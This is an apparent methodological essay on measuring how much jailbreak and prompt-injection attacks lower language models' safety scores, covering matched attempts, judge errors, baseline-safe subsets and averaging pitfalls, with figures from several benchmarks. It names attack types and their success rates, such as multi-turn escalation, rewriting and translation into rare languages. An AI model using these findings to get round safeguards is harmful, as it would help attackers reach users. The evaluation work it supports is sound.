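If an attack gets k attempts, the plain prompts, sent with no attack, should get k attempts too. Junjie Chu and colleagues (2024) compared 17 attacks, allowing each about 50 attempts per prompt but sending the plain prompts only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, they reported success rates of 31% for the plain prompts and 88% for the best attack. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same model 160 plain prompts from that comparison 50 times each, 83% of the prompts got at least one unsafe answer.

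The model's safety score was 69% with one attempt on the plain prompts, 17% with 50 attempts, and 12% under the best attack. At face value, 52 points of the 57-point drop came from asking repeatedly at a high temperature, and 5 came from the attack. Most of the other attacks had success rates below 60% on Llama 2, so they did worse than repeating the question.

This split is approximate. Chouldechova and colleagues did not have the judge that Chu and colleagues used. They expect the two judges to agree on most answers, but they warn against comparing 0.83 directly with 0.88. They also set the temperature to 2.0, which makes answers far more random than usual and is higher than many commercial products allow.

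Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran a similar test at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. They sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each. The model had scored 100% safe under all three of their judges with one attempt per request, but with 100 attempts it scored 50% under a language model with written instructions, 20% under a trained classifier, and 0% under a program that looks for refusal phrases. An informal reading of the answers gave a safety score of about 58%.

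The judges differ so much partly because each additional answer gives a judge another chance to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers would flag at least one of 50 safe answers for 39.5% of prompts. A judge accurate enough for one-attempt scoring may therefore be unusable for best-of-k scoring.

Llama 2 came out in 2023, so these percentages don't indicate how current systems behave. Repetition still matters at much lower failure rates, since 15 attempts raised the attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 tenfold.

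Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing the unaltered requests both once and as many times as the attack allows, with the same settings. A tester would then report three scores:

- the clean score with one attempt
- the clean score with k attempts
- the attacked score with k attempts

The drop from the clean one-attempt score to the clean k-attempt score comes from asking again, and any further drop to the attacked score comes from the attack.

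The tester should count every answer that the attacker can use, including those produced while searching for an effective rewrite of the request. In the main experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, one rewriting attack drew up to 25 answers from the system, but the judge chose only among the last five. If the attacker can use any of the 25, each plain prompt should also get 25 tries. Even then the effort is unequal, because the attack also needs computing power to produce its rewrites.

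Using one-attempt scoring in both runs is simpler. The draft MLCommons benchmark does this by counting each attack version separately. If it counted a seed prompt as unsafe whenever any of its versions succeeded, adding attack types could lower the attacked score but never raise it, even if the new types were no more effective than the old ones.

### The same prompts, settings, filters and judge

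The clean and attacked runs need the same seed prompts, because harder prompts lower the score by themselves. They also need the same version of the system with the same settings. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports Cisco's tests of 15 commercial models. When the testers turned on one model's reasoning mode (Grok 4.1 Fast), the success rate of attacks spread over a conversation fell from 88.30% to 43.47%. If a tester ran the clean prompts with reasoning on and the attack with reasoning off, the drop in score would include the effect of the changed setting as well as the attack.

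Safeguards such as filters can change a result just as much. VentureBeat reports that in a test of Claude Opus 4.8 as a coding assistant, 7.03% of single attack attempts succeeded without safeguards and 2.09% succeeded with them. Whether to include safeguards depends on what the score is meant to measure. A developer who wants to improve the model may prefer to test it alone. A customer needs results for the product with its safeguards on, and a drop measured without them may be a poor guide to those results.

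Differences in filters and in attempts can also combine to give an absurd result. VentureBeat gives these success rates for prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a graphical interface:

| | 1 attempt | 200 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| With safeguards | not given | 57.1% |

The safeguards lowered the success rate by 21.5 points at 200 attempts. But if the rate after one attempt without safeguards were compared to the rate after 200 attempts with safeguards, the safeguards would seem to have raised it from 17.8% to 57.1%.

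The judge should also stay the same, including its instructions and the threshold for counting an answer as unsafe. When Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, the attack succeeded on 92% of requests to Llama 2 according to the program that looks for refusal phrases, but on only 2% according to the language-model judge. The success rate on the plain requests was 0% with both judges, so the drop was either 92 points or 2, depending on the judge. Using one judge throughout removes this source of difference, but it doesn't guarantee that the scores are valid, since a judge may make more mistakes on disguised requests than on plain ones.

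### Attacks fixed in advance or adapted to each system

Testers can prepare the attack versions beforehand and send every system the same ones, or they can adapt the attack to each system's answers.

Fixed attacks make systems easier to compare. Every system faces the same prompts, so no system scores worse merely because its tester was more skilled or patient. Other people can repeat the test, and a developer can rerun it after an update. These are good reasons for a public benchmark to use fixed attacks, as the MLCommons draft does.

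A system may resist a fixed list of attacks but fail against slightly different ones, especially if its developer has trained it on attacks like those on the list. CAISI, a centre at the US standards institute NIST, found this when it tested whether attackers could hijack systems that carry out tasks for a user. An upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much more robust than its predecessor against attacks from earlier tests, but when CAISI developed new attacks for the upgraded version, the success rate rose sharply. The improvement was real, but the results on the fixed attacks greatly overstated how well the new version would resist a determined attacker.

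Adapted attacks are closer to what real attackers do, since real attackers can also look for a system's weaknesses. But the score then depends partly on how hard the testers searched. If they spend a week on one system and a day on another, a larger drop for the first may be due to the extra time.

A compromise is to fix the attacker's method and budget instead of the prompts. Every system would face the same attacking model, with the same number of attempts per seed prompt and the same stopping rule, though the prompts would differ. The score then measures how successful an attacker with those resources is. The reported result must include the budget, because a different budget can reverse a ranking.

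Nguyen and colleagues found such a reversal on the model Vicuna. The rewriting attack succeeded on 64% of requests and a fictional-scenario attack on 32%. They then gave both attacks five answers per request, which was fewer than before for the rewriting attack and more for the fictional scenario. The rewriting attack's rate fell to 16% and the fictional scenario's rose to 66%. They also cut the number of separate searches in the rewriting attack from five to one, so they don't attribute the whole reversal to the number of answers.

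Testers who adapt an attack should measure its final success on seed prompts that they didn't use to develop it. Otherwise, they may choose an attack that did well on the development prompts by luck. Suppose that 20 attacks each have a true success rate of 40%, and a tester tries them all on 100 prompts. If their results are independent, the best attack will score about 49% on average. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore distinguish success on the prompts used to build an attack from success on new ones, though a tester may be interested in either.

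### Seed prompts that are not harmful

A clean baseline can be wrong even if the clean and attacked runs match in every respect. For example, if a seed prompt asks for nothing harmful, a helpful answer to it should not count as a failure.

Chouldechova and colleagues found many such prompts among the 160 that Chu and colleagues wrote to test compliance with the usage policies of large AI providers. In the adult content category, one prompt asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asks how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. The plain prompts had success rates between 31% and 52%, depending on the model, and between 80% and 94% in some categories. These rates are less alarming than they look because the set includes many prompts like these two.

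Chouldechova and colleagues checked all ten prompts in the political activities category against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. They judged that a helpful answer would clearly break the policy for only one prompt. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Many of the prompts ask whether the system *can* produce campaign material, so a system could answer "yes" without producing any. In the sample answers they reviewed, Llama 3 refused the one prompt that was a clear violation. Yet Chu and colleagues had reported that attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeeded most often in this category, over 80% of the time.

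How harmless prompts affect the drop depends on how the judge scores helpful answers to them. In a hypothetical test of 100 prompts, 70 are harmful and 30 are harmless. The system scores 95% on the harmful prompts in plain form and 55% under attack, and it always answers the harmless ones helpfully.

| | Clean baseline | Attacked score | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful prompts only | 95.0% | 55.0% | 40 points | 42% |
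| All prompts, judge labels every helpful answer unsafe | 66.5% | 38.5% | 28 points | 42% |
| All prompts, judge recognises harmless answers as safe | 96.5% | 68.5% | 28 points | 29% |

With either judge, the harmless prompts reduce the absolute drop from 40 points to 28, because the attack cannot change the verdicts on those prompts. A strict judge also makes the system look unsafe on plain prompts, while a careful judge makes it look safer under attack than it is. In practice the distortion may be less regular, since a system might refuse a harmless question that an attack has made look suspicious.

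Chouldechova and colleagues ran each of these same 160 prompts 50 times. Some of the 0.83 success rate in that test probably comes from answers that didn't warrant refusal.

A tester can avoid this problem by having people check each seed prompt against a written definition of an unsafe answer before the test begins. Removing prompts afterwards because a system answered them is worse, since this would also remove harmful prompts on which the system really failed, and the clean baseline would miss those weaknesses.

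### When the baseline is itself an attack

Some comparisons have no clean baseline. In the Cisco tests, Conley and Chang compared single-message attacks with attacks in which the attacker could adapt over several conversation turns. They report attack success rates, so a higher figure means a less safe system.

| | Single message | Conversation | Change in percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
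| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

The attack success rate for GPT-5.4 was nine times as high in conversations as with single messages. But the single messages were already attacks, including paraphrased requests and messages that imitated system instructions, and Cisco's team had selected them partly because they often worked. The table therefore compares two kinds of attack and doesn't show how any of these models answers a plain hazardous request.

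It is also unclear how much of that difference comes from using a conversation. Each model received 2,006 single messages, while the conversation results come from 6,986 attacks across all 15 models, or about 466 per model. Conley and Chang do not state that the two sets contain the same requests. If they differ, one set may be harder to refuse. The attackers in the conversations could also adapt to earlier answers, unlike the senders of single messages.

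Attacks on all three of Amazon's Nova models had much lower success rates in conversations than in single messages, by 26 to 35 points. An attacker who can continue a conversation should normally do at least as well as one who must stop after the first message, if both want the same thing. The lower rates may therefore reflect differences in the requests or the labelling, though these models may also have defences that work better in conversations.

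Cisco sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in showing that common safety tests miss important risks. Its testers examined the models without the filters and instructions of a finished product, and Conley and Chang did not recheck the success labels for their analysis. The results still support their narrower finding that a model's rank in the single-message test poorly predicted its rank in the conversation test. Conley and Chang suggest manually reviewing any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 points. That rule would flag eight of the 15 models, including the three Nova models that did better in conversations.

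To measure how much conversation adds to an attack, a tester would send the same seed prompts in plain form, in a single-message attack and in a conversation attack. Each plain prompt and single-message attack would get as many attempts as the attacker has turns in the conversation, and the same judge would label every answer.

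## What do averages over parts of a test hide?

The draft MLCommons benchmark combines twelve hazard categories with at least 19 attack types, so each system's headline figure averages more than 200 separate drops. An average of 20 points can come from 200 drops of about 20 points each, or from a minority of very large drops among many tiny ones. A developer would respond differently to those two results.

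### Hazard categories

The table gives the average scores that Goel and colleagues report for their 39 text systems. The last column shows each drop divided by its baseline.

| Hazard | Clean baseline | Attacked score | Absolute drop (points) | Relative drop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hate | 88.90% | 63.19% | **25.71** | 28.9% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 79.90% | 56.38% | 23.51 | **29.4%** |
| Defamation | 81.77% | 58.50% | 23.27 | 28.5% |
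| Non-violent crimes | 82.26% | 59.99% | 22.27 | 27.1% |
| Intellectual property | 88.13% | 65.87% | 22.26 | 25.3% |
| Privacy | 85.15% | 63.81% | 21.34 | 25.1% |
| Specialized advice | 84.90% | 64.58% | 20.32 | 23.9% |
| Sex-related crimes | 81.92% | 61.93% | 19.99 | 24.4% |
| Violent crimes | 75.18% | 55.85% | 19.33 | 25.7% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 77.33% | 59.15% | 18.18 | 23.5% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 73.92% | 58.67% | 15.25 | 20.6% |
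| Sexual content | 59.28% | 52.87% | 6.41 | 10.8% |
| Overall | 79.89% | 60.07% | 19.81 | 24.8% |

Hate prompts lost the most points, but prompts about indiscriminate weapons (chemical, biological, nuclear and similar) lost the largest share of their baseline. Prompts about violent crimes ranked ninth by points lost and fifth by share of baseline lost. Eleven of the twelve hazards had drops within six points of the overall drop, and Goel and colleagues conclude that the overall drop is not due to a small group of hazards.

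That conclusion is about the average of 39 systems. If one system lost 45 points on privacy and another lost none, their average would look ordinary. A company choosing a product needs the table for that product. But with only about 100 seed prompts per hazard, the largest of the twelve drops will often be partly due to chance.

The overall scores are also simple averages of the twelve hazard scores, so each hazard has the same weight. This is a reasonable default for a public benchmark, but few products receive equal numbers of requests about defamation, weapons and self-harm. Suppose half of the hazardous requests to a companionship app concern sexual content, 30% concern self-harm and 20% concern sex-related crimes. With those weights, the same results give a baseline of 68.2%, an attacked score of 56.4% and a drop of 11.8 points. This drop is much smaller than the published 19.8 points,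 even though the attacked score is also lower than the published one.

The five image-and-text systems are a milder case. Goel and colleagues report an overall drop of 25.27 points, but the unweighted mean of the five hazard drops is 24.67. The difference suggests that hazards with more prompts counted for more in the overall figure. Both figures are correct, but readers need to know which kind of average they have before comparing it with a result from another test.

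### Strong attacks among weak ones

The drop in score varies more between attack types than between hazards. Goel and colleagues found that their two most effective attack types had a large effect on the average score, while the least effective had almost none. They note that the overall result weights every type equally, so the weaker types dampen the effect of the stronger ones.

Suppose nine attack types each lower a system's score by 2 points and a tenth lowers it by 60. The mean drop is (9 × 2 + 60) / 10, or 7.8 points. If the tester adds ten more attacks that each lower the score by 2 points, the mean drop falls to 4.9, although the system hasn't changed and the strongest attack still lowers its score by 60.

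The table compares this system, A, with a system B that loses 10 points under every attack type. Both have a clean baseline of 95%. A seed prompt is "broken" if at least one of its ten attack versions gets an unsafe answer.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mean drop | 7.8 points | 10 points |
| Drop under the worst attack type | 60 points | 10 points |
| Seed prompts broken, if the failures overlap as much as possible | 65% | 15% |
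| Seed prompts broken, if the failures are independent | 82% | 80% |

System A does better on the mean and much worse on the worst attack type. The mean drop applies to an attacker who picks one of the ten methods at random, and the worst drop to one who knows which method works best. For an attacker who tries all ten on every request, the relevant measure is the share of prompts broken by at least one method. That share depends on whether the attacks succeed on the same prompts, which can't be determined from the mean or the worst drop. Against this attacker, System B could therefore be far safer than A or almost as unsafe.

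Goel and colleagues note that an attacker needs to succeed only once, so any number of unsafe answers above zero could represent nearly the same risk. For this reason, they do not present their score as a risk assessment. But their method records one verdict for each seed prompt and attack type, which is enough to calculate the share of prompts that at least one attack broke.

If testers count a success whenever any of the ten attack types works on a prompt, they must also try each plain prompt ten times so that the number of attempts matches. After picking the worst attack, they should rerun it on new seed prompts, because which attack comes out worst depends partly on luck.

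Another approach is to count strong attacks. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI security, ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. It calls an attack a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a risk domain such as chemical weapons. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that 18 of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An average over all 1,000 would have depended mostly on the other 982. Neither the random nor the expert-guided attacks included a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The count leaves out attacks below the threshold, even one that works on 70% of requests.

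Gray Swan, an AI safety company, reports its prompt injection results as the share of cases in which an attacker compromised the system at least once in 15 attacks. The shares range from 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

The average also depends on how testers group the attacks. If the nine weak attacks on system A are variations on one trick, the tester could average them first and then average that result with the remaining attack, which gives (2 + 60) / 2, or 31 points instead of 7.8. Goel and colleagues want the selection of attacks to represent what attackers do in practice. Equal weights are unlikely to achieve that, since attackers tend to stop using methods that fail.

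Cisco's results for single-message and conversation attacks show that a pooled average can hide large differences between models. Gemini 3 Pro did far worse against conversation attacks than against single-message attacks, while Amazon Nova 2 Lite did far worse against single-message attacks. About four fifths of the attacks on each model were single messages. Pooling all the attacks gives nearly equal attack success rates, 28.5% for Gemini and 29.1% for Nova, but giving the two kinds of attack equal weight produces 46% for Gemini and 21% for Nova.

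Conley and Chang recommend that developers publish the success rate for each family of attack strategies with every model release. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes five families behind most of the conversation results, including role-play and gradual escalation. The gap between the most and least exposed models was large within each family, so even results by family need to be reported separately for each model.

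### Averaging relative drops

If the weights are fixed, averaging the absolute drops across categories gives the same result as averaging the scores first and then computing the drop. With relative drops, the two methods can give different results. Suppose a system's score falls from 90% to 45% in one category and from 10% to 9% in another, with equal numbers of prompts. The relative drops are 50% and 10%, and their mean is 30%. Averaging the scores first gives a baseline of 50% and an attacked score of 27%, which is a relative drop of 46%.

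The second method weights each category in proportion to its baseline. The category that started at 90% therefore counts nine times as much as the other, and the result is 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 10% = 46%, the share of all safe answers that the system lost. The mean of the ratios, 30%, is the average loss per category, and it counts a category with hardly any safe answers as much as one with many.

When categories have similar baselines, the mean of their relative drops is close to the relative drop between their mean scores. For the twelve MLCommons hazards, the two figures are 24.4% and 24.8%. The gap widens if a category's baseline is near zero. In a category of 20 prompts, for example, a rise from one safe answer to three is a relative drop of −200%.

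As Ackerman and colleagues pointed out, the relative drop for a seed prompt is undefined if the system responded unsafely to the plain prompt but safely under attack. Leaving such prompts out makes the average drop look too large, because the system became safer on them.

In the invented test of 1,200 prompts from earlier, 960 prompts were safe at baseline. Under attack, 300 of these turned unsafe, while 60 of the 240 that were unsafe at baseline turned safe.

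| Method | Calculation | Relative drop |
|---|---|---:|
| Use the total scores | (960 − 720) / 960 | 25.0% |
| Average over prompts, leaving out the 60 undefined ones | 300 / 1,140 | 26.3% |
| Average over prompts, leaving out all 240 with an unsafe baseline | 300 / 960 | 31.3% |

The middle row uses Ackerman and colleagues' rule that the drop is zero when both answers fail. A tester could publish any of these three figures as the average relative drop.

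Undefined values also make comparisons between systems uneven. If one system has a baseline of zero in a category, the tester averages its relative drops over only the remaining categories, while the averages for other systems cover every category. That system's average then leaves out the category where it did worst.

### The baseline-safe subset

Some testers deliberately attack only the baseline-safe subset, the seed prompts that got a safe answer before the attack, and report the share whose answers become unsafe. In the invented test, this share is 300 out of 960, or 31.3%.

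Using this subset keeps failures on the plain prompts from counting as successes for the attack. It also measures how often disguising a request that the system refuses gets past the refusal, which matters to both attackers and developers.

Restricting the test to prompts the system passes at baseline can also remove bad seed prompts. If a judge labels every helpful answer unsafe, harmless questions that the system answers fail at baseline and drop out. The remaining prompts are closer to the ones the tester meant to include. The restriction also saves money, because the tester doesn't pay to attack prompts on which the system already fails.

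But the subset leaves out every prompt that the system answered unsafely at baseline. A system that answers 90% of plain hazardous requests unsafely can look robust on the remaining 10%. The subset also starts at 100% safe by definition, so its score cannot rise, and the result omits the 60 prompts that became safer in the invented test. A report therefore has to show the clean baseline for all prompts beside any subset result.

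### When a better system gets the worse average

Each system has its own baseline-safe subset, so the mix of categories can differ between systems. The invented results below are for a test with 400 prompts about weapons and 400 requests for specialised advice.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weapons prompts safe at baseline | 100 | 400 |
| Of these, unsafe under attack | 60 (60%) | 220 (55%) |
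| Advice prompts safe at baseline | 400 | 400 |
| Of these, unsafe under attack | 80 (20%) | 60 (15%) |
| All prompts safe at baseline | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, unsafe under attack | 140 (28%) | 280 (35%) |

System B loses a smaller share of its safe answers than system A in both categories, but a larger share overall. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens because attacks succeed more often on weapons prompts, which make up half of system B's subset but only a fifth of system A's. System A's subset has so few because it answered 300 weapons prompts unsafely even without an attack, and leaving those out makes its overall loss smaller.

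The reversal disappears when the two categories get equal weight, with an average loss of 40% for system A and 35% for system B. It also disappears when all 800 prompts are scored. System A then scores 45% under attack and system B scores 65%, assuming that no prompts that were unsafe at baseline turn safe.

If testers send every attack version to every system and count every answer, the safety scores cannot show this reversal, because every system is scored on the same mix of prompts. The draft MLCommons benchmark has this design. The reversal can still occur if one system fails to answer many prompts in a category, or if testers run more attacks on some categories than on others.

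An uneven mix can also create a difference between averages. TELUS Digital (2026), a company that sells AI services and security testing, ran more than 620,000 attack tests on 34 models. The averages for Chinese and Western models differed by 7.7 percentage points. TELUS Digital attributes almost all of that gap to the larger number of small models in the Chinese group, since models with 10 billion parameters or fewer failed to resist attacks 86% of the time.

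To compare two systems on the same mix of prompts, a tester can keep only those that both answered safely at baseline. But this subset leaves out every prompt that either system failed at baseline, and it shrinks whenever the tester adds a weak system to the comparison.

### Prompts that were safe by chance

A baseline-safe subset can show a drop even without an attack. Suppose a system always answers 50 of 100 prompts safely and answers each of the other 50 safely in 60% of runs. Its true safety score is 80%.

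In the first clean run, the system answers safely on the 50 reliable prompts and, on average, on 30 of the others. The tester keeps these 80 and sends them again without changing anything. The 50 reliable prompts get safe answers again, but only 18 of the other 30 (60%) do. The subset's score therefore falls 15 points with no attack, from 100% to 85% (68 of 80).

The tester selected the 30 less reliable prompts after a lucky answer, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next run. This is an example of regression to the mean. If *p* is a prompt's chance of a safe answer, the expected share of selected prompts that are safe again is the average of *p*² divided by the average of *p*:

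(0.5 × 1² + 0.5 × 0.6²) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85

The result is 100% only if every prompt is either always safe or never safe, which isn't true of real systems. Bret Kinsella of TELUS Digital describes models that blocked an attack nine times and failed on the tenth, and the repeated tests of Llama 2 showed the same kind of variation on plain prompts with no attack.

This effect does not change the absolute drop over all 100 prompts. The 20 prompts left out after the first run all belong to the less reliable group, so 12 of them would get a safe answer the second time. These 12 offset the 12 that turned unsafe, so the full score stays at 80%.

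To correct the subset result, the tester needs two clean runs, one to select the prompts and another, with new answers, to measure their baseline score. Suppose the 80 selected prompts score 60% under attack. The drop is 40 points from the 100% they scored at selection, but 25 points from the 85% they scored in the second clean run. Only the 25-point drop is evidence about the attack.

Stricter selection reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. If the tester keeps only prompts the system answered safely in all three clean runs, about 61 of the 100 remain, and a fourth clean run gives 93% safe answers. Stricter selection also excludes more of the prompts that the system answers safely only some of the time. Attacks may succeed most easily on those prompts, so the result can understate the danger.

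If the system's settings make it give the same answer every time, the tester learns little from a second run. The tester could instead use a harmless rewording of each plain prompt as the fresh baseline, measure how many refusals are lost when only the wording changes, and subtract that loss from the loss under attack.

### Conditioning by category in CLEAR-Bias

Cantini, Orsino and colleagues (2025) applied a baseline condition to whole categories in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness to Bias Elicitation in Large Language Models*. Their test, CLEAR-Bias, is designed to make a model express stereotypes. It has 20 plain prompts in each of ten bias categories, including age, religion and combinations such as gender with ethnicity. Seven attack types, each in three variants, turn these 200 prompts into 4,200 attack versions.

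A language-model judge sorts each answer into one of four classes: refusal, unbiased answer, stereotype or reversed stereotype. The safety score for a category is the average of robustness and fairness. Robustness is the share of refusals and unbiased answers. Fairness is 1 minus the difference between the shares of stereotypes and reversed stereotypes. For example, if 50% of the answers are refusals or unbiased, 40% are stereotypes and 10% are reversed stereotypes, robustness is 0.5, fairness is 0.7 and the safety score is 0.6. This score therefore differs from the share of safe answers that other tests use.

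Cantini and colleagues test attacks on a model in a given category only if its safety score on that category's plain prompts is at least 0.5. For each attack, they divide the drop in the category's score by its score on the plain prompts. They average these relative drops over the attacked categories, and then over the attacks. The result, which they call the expected safety reduction, estimates the effect of an attack chosen at random.

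The paper also reports a final safety score, which averages all ten categories. It uses the lowest score under any attack for the categories that were attacked and the original score for the rest. The table shows five of the paper's ten models, and its category counts come from the published baseline scores.

| | Baseline safety | Categories attacked | Expected safety reduction | Final safety |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
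| Phi-4 | 0.64 | 8 | 9% | 0.48 |
| Gemma2 27B | 0.635 | 8 | 37% | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.405 | 4 | 45% | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 3 | −13% | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.205 | 0 | none | 0.20 |

GPT-4o mini had the lowest baseline of the ten models. None of its categories reached 0.5, so it had no expected safety reduction. Age and disability, two of the categories where the models did worst, did not reach 0.5 for any model, so the attack results contain no information about them.

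Llama 3.1 8B apparently became 13% safer under attack, the best result of the nine models with a reported value. This average, which comes from three categories, hides a successful attack. Prompt injection, which here means telling the model to ignore a harmless first task, lowered the model's safety by 34%, but four other attack types raised it enough to outweigh that loss. Cantini and colleagues take the 13% gain as a sign of strong resistance, although the model's final safety score, which uses the worst attack, fell from 0.46 to 0.39.

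The threshold also makes the subset sensitive to single answers. With 20 prompts in a category, changing one answer from a refusal to a stereotype can lower the score from 0.50 to 0.45 and remove the category from the attack phase. Of the 100 combinations of model and category, five scored exactly 0.50 and ten scored 0.45. If GPT-4o mini had refused one more religion prompt instead of answering with a stereotype, it would have had one category to attack instead of none.

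Cantini and colleagues select categories whose scores pass a threshold, then measure each category's drop from that same score. A category that passed by luck will tend to score lower when tested again, so some of the drop may be a selection effect. The final score is the lowest of many, each based on about 20 prompts, so it is also low partly by chance.

They also dropped an attack for a given model if more than 33% of the model's refusals under that attack came from failing to understand the request. An attack in code or a rare language can confuse a small model enough to cause such refusals. They applied this rule six times, across Phi-4, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma2 2B. For all three, they dropped the machine translation attack, which was the most effective on average against the remaining models.

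Dropping such cases makes sense for testing whether a model recognises harmful requests, though a confused refusal is still a safe answer if the aim is to measure what users receive. With these cases dropped, the expected safety reduction for those three models covers fewer attacks than it does for the others.

These differences matter most when Cantini and colleagues compare generations of models. They report that newer models in several families are safer on plain prompts but more vulnerable to certain attacks. Gemma 7B had a reduction of −11% on three categories, while its successor, Gemma2 27B, had a reduction of 37% on eight. The newer model may be easier to manipulate, but it also faced attacks in categories where the older one had already failed. GPT-3.5 Turbo's figure of 32.5% comes from the religion category alone. A fairer comparison would use only the categories in which both generations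 passed the threshold.

### Conditioning by question in StabilityBench

Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the condition to individual questions in *StabilityBench*. They placed existing test questions inside short conversations, such as ones with a simulated user who speaks English as a second language or a follow-up message that suggests a wrong answer. Most of these changes imitate ordinary use rather than an attack. One of their four tests, StrongReject, measures whether models refuse harmful requests.

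Their degradation rate is the share of originally correct answers that become incorrect after the change. Their flip rate is the share of all questions whose verdict changes in either direction. In the invented test of 1,200 prompts, the degradation rate would be 300 / 960, or 31.3%, and the flip rate 360 / 1,200, or 30%. Because the two rates have different denominators, subtracting one from the other does not give the number of answers that improved.

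On 100 questions from StrongReject, the simulated users produced degradation rates between 2.5% and 12.5%. Kondrup and colleagues see these as considerable effects on the models' safeguards. But they used a temperature of 0.7, at which answers vary between runs, so some of the degradation could occur without any simulated user. For example, a model might always answer 90 of the questions safely and answer each of the other 10 safely 60% of the time. Repeating the run with nothing changed would then give a degradation rate of about 2.5%, the bottom of the reported range. A rate of 12.5% would require far more questions with answers that vary between runs.

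The results are averages over five runs, which makes the rate steadier. Averaging doesn't remove the selection effect if correct answers are selected separately in each run and then compared with new ones. Running the original questions a second time and scoring them in the same way would show how much to subtract.

The definition of a failure also varies within the paper. In the main text, an answer on a test with a grading scale counts as a flip when its grade changes by more than 0.3. In the appendix, any fall from a perfect grade in the simulated conversations counts as degradation, so a drop from 1.0 to 0.9 is a failure only under the appendix's rule.

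The StrongReject results have a separate weakness. A language model used as a checker confirmed that only 35% of the altered questions still asked for the same thing, compared with at least 93% in the other three tests. Kondrup and colleagues attribute this partly to the checker refusing to handle harmful material, and call for further tests on other safety benchmarks.

### What to state with a subset result

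A percentage from a baseline-safe subset means little without the rule used to select the subset. That rule includes the number of clean answers per prompt, the threshold for counting them as safe, and whether the tester selected prompts or whole categories. The tester should also say whether the baseline comes from the selection run or a fresh one.

Readers need to know the size of each system's subset. A loss of 30% could mean 300 prompts out of 1,000 or three out of ten, and a small subset often means that the system did badly before the attack. If the result combines several categories or attack types, readers also need the weights, and preferably the separate results, so that they can apply weights that suit their own product.

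Exclusions belong in the same place, with a count and a reason for each kind: undefined ratios, attacks the model misunderstood, answers that never arrived. For the invented test, with a second clean run added, a complete statement might read as follows:

> We tested 1,200 seed prompts, 100 in each of twelve hazards, with one attack type. In the first clean run, 960 received a safe answer. Of these, 300 (31%) received an unsafe answer under attack, compared with 96 (10%) in a second clean run. We weighted every prompt equally and excluded no answers. Over all 1,200 prompts, the safety score was 80% in the first clean run and 60% under attack.

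This statement shows that about 21 of the 31 percentage points are evidence that the attack had an effect, and that the system had failed on 240 prompts before the attack began.

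## How do the judge's errors change the drop?

A judge mislabels some of the answers behind a safety score, and it can do so in two ways. The missed-harm rate is the share of unsafe answers it labels safe, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe answers it labels unsafe. Here, an answer is "unsafe" if careful human readers, working from a written definition, would call it unsafe.

Published error rates are often calculated as a share of all answers, rather than of only the unsafe or only the safe ones. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compares a judge with human experts on 270 answers and reports a false negative rate of 9.6%, which it describes as missing one violation in ten. That rate is 26 missed violations divided by all 270 answers. The paper's other figures imply that about 194 answers were unsafe and 76 were safe. The judge therefore missed about 13% of the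 unsafe answers. It also wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe ones, which the paper reports as a false positive rate of 3.7%.

### From the true score to the observed score

The judge labels an answer safe either correctly or because it missed the harm, so:

observed score = true score × (1 − false-alarm rate) + (1 − true score) × missed-harm rate

Suppose both error rates are 10%. A true baseline of 80% gives an observed score of 72 + 2 = 74%, and a true attacked score of 60% gives 54 + 4 = 58%. The observed drop is 16 points instead of 20. If the error rates are the same in both runs, subtracting one observed score from the other gives a simple rule:

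observed drop = true drop × (1 − false-alarm rate − missed-harm rate)

Statisticians call the factor in brackets Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Errors at the same rates in both runs therefore make an attack look weaker than it is.

The relative drop shrinks less, from 25% to 21.6% in the example. If the judge had a false-alarm rate of 20% and missed no harm, the scores would be 64% and 48%, and the relative drop would still be 25%. False alarms lower both scores by the same proportion, so they cancel out in the division, but missed harm does not.

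Errors also create flips. Suppose an attack changes nothing, and the judge errs independently on 10% of the answers in each run. The verdict would then change on 18% of the prompts, or 216 in a test of 1,200, with half of the flips in each direction. In practice, the number would probably be lower, since a judge tends to repeat its mistakes on similar answers.

### The MLCommons judge

Goel and colleagues chose the judge for the draft MLCommons benchmark by testing five candidates on 921 items with known labels, to which they had applied every attack type. The chosen judge had a "false non-violating rate" of 17.1% and a "false violating rate" of 29.7%.

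The paper does not define these rates, but the other candidates' results show that they must be the missed-harm rate and the false-alarm rate. One candidate had a false non-violating rate of 84.8%, and another had a false violating rate of 75.9%. If these were shares of all 921 items, at least 84.8% of the set would be unsafe and at least 75.9% safe, which is impossible because they total more than 100%. Reading them as shares of each verdict leads to a similar contradiction.

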